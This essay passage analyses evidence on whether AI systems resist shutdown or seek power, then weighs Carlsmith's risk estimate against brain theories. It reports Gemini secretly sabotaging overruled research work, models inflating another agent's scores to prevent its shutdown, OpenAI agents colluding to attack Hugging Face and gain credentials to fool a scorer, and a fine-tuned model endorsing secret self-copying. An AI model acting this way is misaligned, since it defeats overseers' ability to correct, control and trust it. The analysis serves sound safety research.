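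In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, and been overruled. In 19 of 20 runs, it blocked or altered the work without permission, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Several other models also intervened, but they nearly always disclosed it.

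Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion doesn't obviously explain the secrecy. Its stated motive was concern for the model the team was about to change. A drive for self-preservation would explain this only if Gemini thought of that model as itself.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a simpler test of loyalty between AI systems. A model has to score the work of another AI agent, under a company policy of shutting down any agent that scores below a threshold, such as 80. The other agent's true score is below the threshold, so an honest score would lead to its shutdown. The study found that models inflated such scores and took other actions to prevent the shutdown, against their users' instructions.

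The model doing the marking gains nothing obvious from keeping the other agent running. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones, or even strangers. They also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The first two explanations are simpler. One could test them by having the model mark the work of a human employee who will lose their job if they score below the same threshold. If the model is just as generous to the employee, it is probably being lenient in general rather than favouring other AIs.

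### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is better evidence about resources than any of these tests, because the agents had days to act and the consequences were real. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

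OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on these targets looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found improper ways to get the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answers. They spent days on an attack to get around this check, which OpenAI wasn't actually running.

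Along the way, the agents obtained login credentials, outside computing resources and administrator access. This is power-seeking in the ordinary sense of instrumental convergence, because none of these was the goal and each could serve many purposes. The formal case for gathering resources is weaker than the one for staying on, but in this incident the agents' pursuit of resources was much more conspicuous than any attempt to stay running.

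Several agents accepted the end of their own runs. Agents that organised the work recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's task or crash its run, but would give the group useful information. This counts against a strong survival drive, but the evidence is weaker because recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, so many volunteers would soon have stopped anyway.

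In a more revealing case, the agent that had started the main message board was running low on budget when another agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent passed on its notes and reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. The office robot would do the same if it cared only about the letters and learned that a second robot would deliver them. An agent attached to its own continuation might have tried to get the newcomer's budget.

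The agents' individual tasks don't fully explain their behaviour, because an agent that sacrificed its own chances of success to help the others was giving up its assigned goal. METR found that agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly from a general inclination to help their peers. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, and agents may also have taken messages from others as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

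The agents could see the results of their actions for days. Kulveit and colleagues thought this kind of closed loop within a task would make models steer the world. The agents steered towards a passing score rather than a more predictable world, which training that rewards success explains more simply than a tendency to make predictions come true. The usual worry about tests is also less relevant here, because the agents knew they were in a test and attacked in order to pass it.

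### Models trained to say they are conscious

If imitation matters, a model's description of itself might affect whether it seeks to keep running. To test this, researchers trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. The examples did not mention shutdown.

Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which it had not done before. It also said it wanted lasting memory and disliked having its reasoning monitored. Training it to claim it was running on a toaster had no comparable effect, so the change didn't come simply from training it to say odd things about itself. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same direction but less.

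The model's actions changed less than what it said. When a user invited it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits to protect the privacy of that reasoning. But it did this openly, and the researchers didn't see it sabotage a task to avoid being shut down.

GPT-4.1 may already have had opinions about how people should treat conscious beings before the training. In an informal check, the original model rated how good or bad various things would be for a conscious AI on a scale from −5 to 5. It gave −4 to both permanent deletion and shutdown to save computing power. Across all the questions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the changes that training had produced. Training may therefore have added a belief that it was conscious, which combined with these existing opinions. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had an even stronger effect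 than the training, which also fits this explanation.

In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to believe that certain advanced AI systems would count as moral persons in 2027. In a conversation about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying itself to survive shutdown. In scenarios that raised conflicts between people and AI less directly, it mostly behaved like the original model. A general survival drive should have appeared in both settings.

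Neither experiment shows how such a model would respond to being shut down after finishing its work. A good way to find out would be to give GPT-4.1 Google DeepMind's version of the maths test before and after it is trained to call itself conscious, with the shutdown notice arriving only after it has submitted its answers. If the original model always complied and the trained one did not, an unfinished task could not explain the difference.

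## Whether the brain theories raise or lower estimates of risk

Several other things would have to happen before a model that resists shutdown in a test could cause a catastrophe. A theory of the brain might raise or lower estimates of how likely some of these steps are, but not others. Carlsmith gave each step a probability in 2021, so one can work out how much the brain theories could change the overall estimate of risk.

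### The parts of Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. The probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true. They fall into four conditions:

| Condition | Carlsmith's premises | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build capable planning agents | Such agents become feasible (65%), and developers have strong incentives to build them (80%) | 52% |
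| The agents have goals that reward power, and act on them | Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%), and some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%) | 26% |
| Correction fails | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone (40%) | 40% |
| The harm is very large | This destroys much of humanity's long-term potential (95%) | 95% |

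Multiplying the four gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. In his November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. That figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises, so it doesn't directly update his earlier estimate. He had spent much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and this had made him more pessimistic. The plan depended on either getting lucky or having less capable AI systems solve the problem in time.

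Carlsmith treats all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true when they judge the later ones, and that adding premises tends to push the product down. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

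### Where each theory matters

Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence supports two of Carlsmith's premises. It is a reason to expect badly aligned agents to seek power. It is also a reason to expect safe agents to be hard to build, because power would help an agent achieve most useful goals. Both premises belong to the second condition, where the brain theories are also most relevant.

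| Theory | Condition | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy principle | None | No change, because it fits agents that accept shutdown as well as agents that resist it |
| Active inference | Goals that reward power | Up or down, depending on the agent's preferences and how far ahead it plans |
| Active inference | Correction fails | Slightly down, if people can read the agent's preferences in its code |
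| Predictive processing, applied to living bodies | Goals that reward power | Slightly down, because a machine with no body to maintain lacks one source of a survival drive |
| Predictive processing, applied to language models | Goals that reward power | Slightly up for systems that developers reward for accuracy after the outputs have affected the world |
| Global workspace theory | Capable planning agents | Slightly up, if a workspace makes agents better planners |
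| Global workspace theory | Correction fails | Up or down, because a workspace may help an agent plan around people but also give them a place to look for its plans |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds a precondition that Carlsmith doesn't list separately. Some AI systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A workspace could help meet this precondition by making the knowledge available to the planner.

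None of the theories affects the fourth condition, and they affect the third only in part. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. But he points out that scientists agreed on the danger of climate change decades ago and the problem is still getting worse. Neuroscience can't tell us whether governments will respond to warnings about AI, because that depends on institutions.

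### How far a theory can move an estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a future kind of agent will seek power dangerously, and then learns that these agents have a global workspace. Most capable agents might have one whether or not they seek power, so suppose the finding has a probability of 0.8 if they do and 0.7 if they don't. Bayes's rule gives the new estimate:

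(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33

The estimate hardly moves because the finding is nearly as likely for agents that seek power as for those that don't. If its probability were 0.8 for agents that seek power and 0.2 for those that don't, the estimate would rise from 0.30 to 0.63. If the two probabilities were equal, the estimate would not change. The free energy principle leaves the estimate unchanged for this reason, whether or not anyone can test it.

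A test that could raise the estimate must also be able to lower it. Under the same assumptions, finding that the agents have no workspace would lower it from 0.30 to 0.22. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also from November 2025, Carlsmith similarly complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

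Applying the workspace finding to Carlsmith's second condition would raise that condition's probability from 26% to 29% and the total from 5.1% to 5.7%. Progress in AI itself makes a bigger difference. AI agents already carry out plans over several days, so the first condition now looks more likely than it did in 2021. Raising its probability from 52% to 90%, with the others unchanged, would bring the total to 8.9%.

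Several weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are reasonably independent. Three independent findings as strong as the workspace finding would raise a risk estimate of 0.30 to 0.39. Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle don't count as three independent findings, because they share many researchers and much of their mathematics and evidence from animals.

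The sceptics' arguments have a limited effect too. Suppose the 0.30 consists of 0.25 for agents that seek power as a means to some other goal and 0.05 for agents with a built-in drive to survive. If Zador, LeCun and Jaeger convinced someone that machines will never have such a drive, their estimate would fall only to 0.25. It would take evidence about the goals that training produces, or about whether agents act on the reasons those goals give them, to lower it much further.

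Carlsmith sees a stronger version of the evolutionary argument. Evolution was never aimed at preventing animals from seeking power, and often favored those that did. Developers can try to prevent it, and may find that this isn't very hard. That would lower the 0.25 as well as the 0.05, but the evidence for it would have to come from training AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposed tenfold reduction likewise rests mainly on goals and plans that people can read.

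### What neuroscientists think

Expert opinion is another kind of evidence, but neuroscientists who have written about AI risk disagree. Zador co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*, but he also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* with Mineault and 13 others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists losing control of advanced agents with harmful goals as a long-term concern. Zador may not have changed his mind, since he already regarded value alignment as unsolved in 2019.

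Others are more dismissive. Blake Richards, who works on both neuroscience and AI, co-wrote the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Mineault and colleagues cite it when they stress more immediate harms. The biologist Jaeger is also sceptical, while Seth worries more about conscious machines.

These are the views of a few people who chose to write on the subject. Thorstad cites several surveys in which many AI experts express some sympathy with claims of existential risk, but there seems to be no comparable survey of neuroscientists. On the other side, Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

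### Copying more of the brain

So far the theories have served as evidence about systems like today's language models, which may have come to resemble brains in some respects but were not designed by copying them. If developers did copy more of the brain, they would change the systems themselves, which could affect the risk much more than any of the updates above.

Applying these theories would likely make AI more capable. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop, says that current AI can't interact with the physical world, is brittle because of how it learns, and uses too much energy and data. The proposed remedies include designing a robot's body and controller together and having systems learn by predicting the results of their own interactions. If these worked, they would make Carlsmith's first condition more likely. They could also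 make AI harder to correct, because an agent that can handle the physical world has more ways to avoid people who want to stop it.

Mineault and colleagues took this problem into account when they assessed ways for neuroscience to make AI safer. They looked at the risks each approach might reduce and at whether it was feasible, and preferred approaches that would improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They considered eight:

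| Approach | Intended benefit |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the brain's sensory systems | AI that copes better with unusual or misleading inputs |
| Simulate brains and bodies, using recordings of neural activity and behaviour | A copy of a mind that includes the traits that make it safe |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | The same, starting from the wiring and activity of neurons |
| Build better cognitive architectures from Bayesian models of thought | AI that works more like a human mind and is easier to check |
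| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | AI that does what people mean and copes better with new situations |
| Recreate the sequence of challenges that evolution set | Built-in guardrails |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Better objectives for AI |
| Use the methods of neuroscience to interpret AI | Better ways to check what a system is doing |

Mineault and colleagues describe many of these proposals as embryonic. They expect a solution based on detailed biophysical simulation to be many years away and to use computing power very inefficiently. But copying only the brain's general principles could miss whatever makes it robust. They therefore recommend working at several levels of detail at once, using scalable, data-driven methods. They also recommend copying the brain selectively, giving priority to features such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand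 other minds.

Most of this has little direct bearing on power-seeking. Better vision would help the office robot recognise the caretaker, but the robot could use that recognition either to stop or to get away. Better interpretation methods would make correction more likely to succeed, and they don't require building anything brain-like into the system.

Two of the approaches do affect goals. If Zador and LeCun are right that survival drives came from evolution, recreating evolution's challenges could bring those drives back. Evolved motives can also go wrong. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents could hide from predators in trees. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. A guardrail evolved the same way might be no more reliable.

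Inferring the brain's reward functions would give developers more control, because they could try to keep the rewards for kindness and leave out hunger and fear. But they would still have to make sure the agent pursued what they intended. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that the learning process in a brain-like AI tends to fit its motives to the reward function too well, so that the AI exploits any errors in the function. If the reward included positive feedback from people, for example, the AI might force people to give it. Carlsmith gives a milder human example. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, partly by giving them a desire for sex, which they can satisfy while using contraception.

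### Human motives as a model for AI

Byrnes hopes to use humans' innate social and moral drives as a starting point for aligning AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. If people can't, he thinks the situation is hopeless anyway. He adds that nobody yet knows what code would produce good social motives. In his account of the brain, these motives depend on the steering subsystem, which would have to respond to things like a friend's distress even though the learning subsystem represents them in unlabelled patterns.

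The argument is a good reason to study human kindness, but it leaves out the difference between people and a very capable AI system. People have roughly similar abilities, and laws and other people restrain them. Even so, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, people fight wars and favour their own families and groups. Developers also could not solve the problem simply by copying an admirable person, because a copy of Gandhi might turn out differently from the original, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

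The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, denies that intelligent agents must become ruthless conquerors, and jokingly cites women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. Carlsmith agrees that many people show little interest in power, but thinks this depends partly on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system with human motives and much greater abilities might find power that easy to get.

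Human-like motives could also make correction harder. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, which are the human equivalents of shutdown and forced changes to an AI's values. A kind office robot that feared its own death as people do might never hurt the caretaker, but it might still hide. Developers could try to copy the kindness without the fear of death, but that may be difficult if Pezzulo and colleagues are right that human empathy grew out of the systems that keep the body alive.

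The two effects could roughly cancel out. Suppose, again as an illustration, that human-like social motives reduced the probability of Carlsmith's second condition from 26% to 20%, but a fear of death raised the chance that correction fails from 40% to 55%. The total would rise from 5.1% to 5.4%. If developers copied the social motives without the fear of death, the total would instead fall to 4.0%. The case for brain-like design therefore depends heavily on whether developers can separate the two.

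Carlsmith doubts that safe AI needs human-like motives. He accepts that an AI pursuing long-term goals with extreme power would be dangerous if its values were even slightly wrong, whether those values were human-like or alien. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and reject any opportunity to go rogue. Their reasons for refusing can be strange, as long as they refuse in the situations they actually encounter. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it doesn't process images as people do.

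The office robot could then be safe without caring about the caretaker, if it reliably rejected every plan that involved avoiding shutdown. But Carlsmith accepts that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in a new situation. He thinks relying on such motives might work, but would be extremely dangerous in systems smarter than people.
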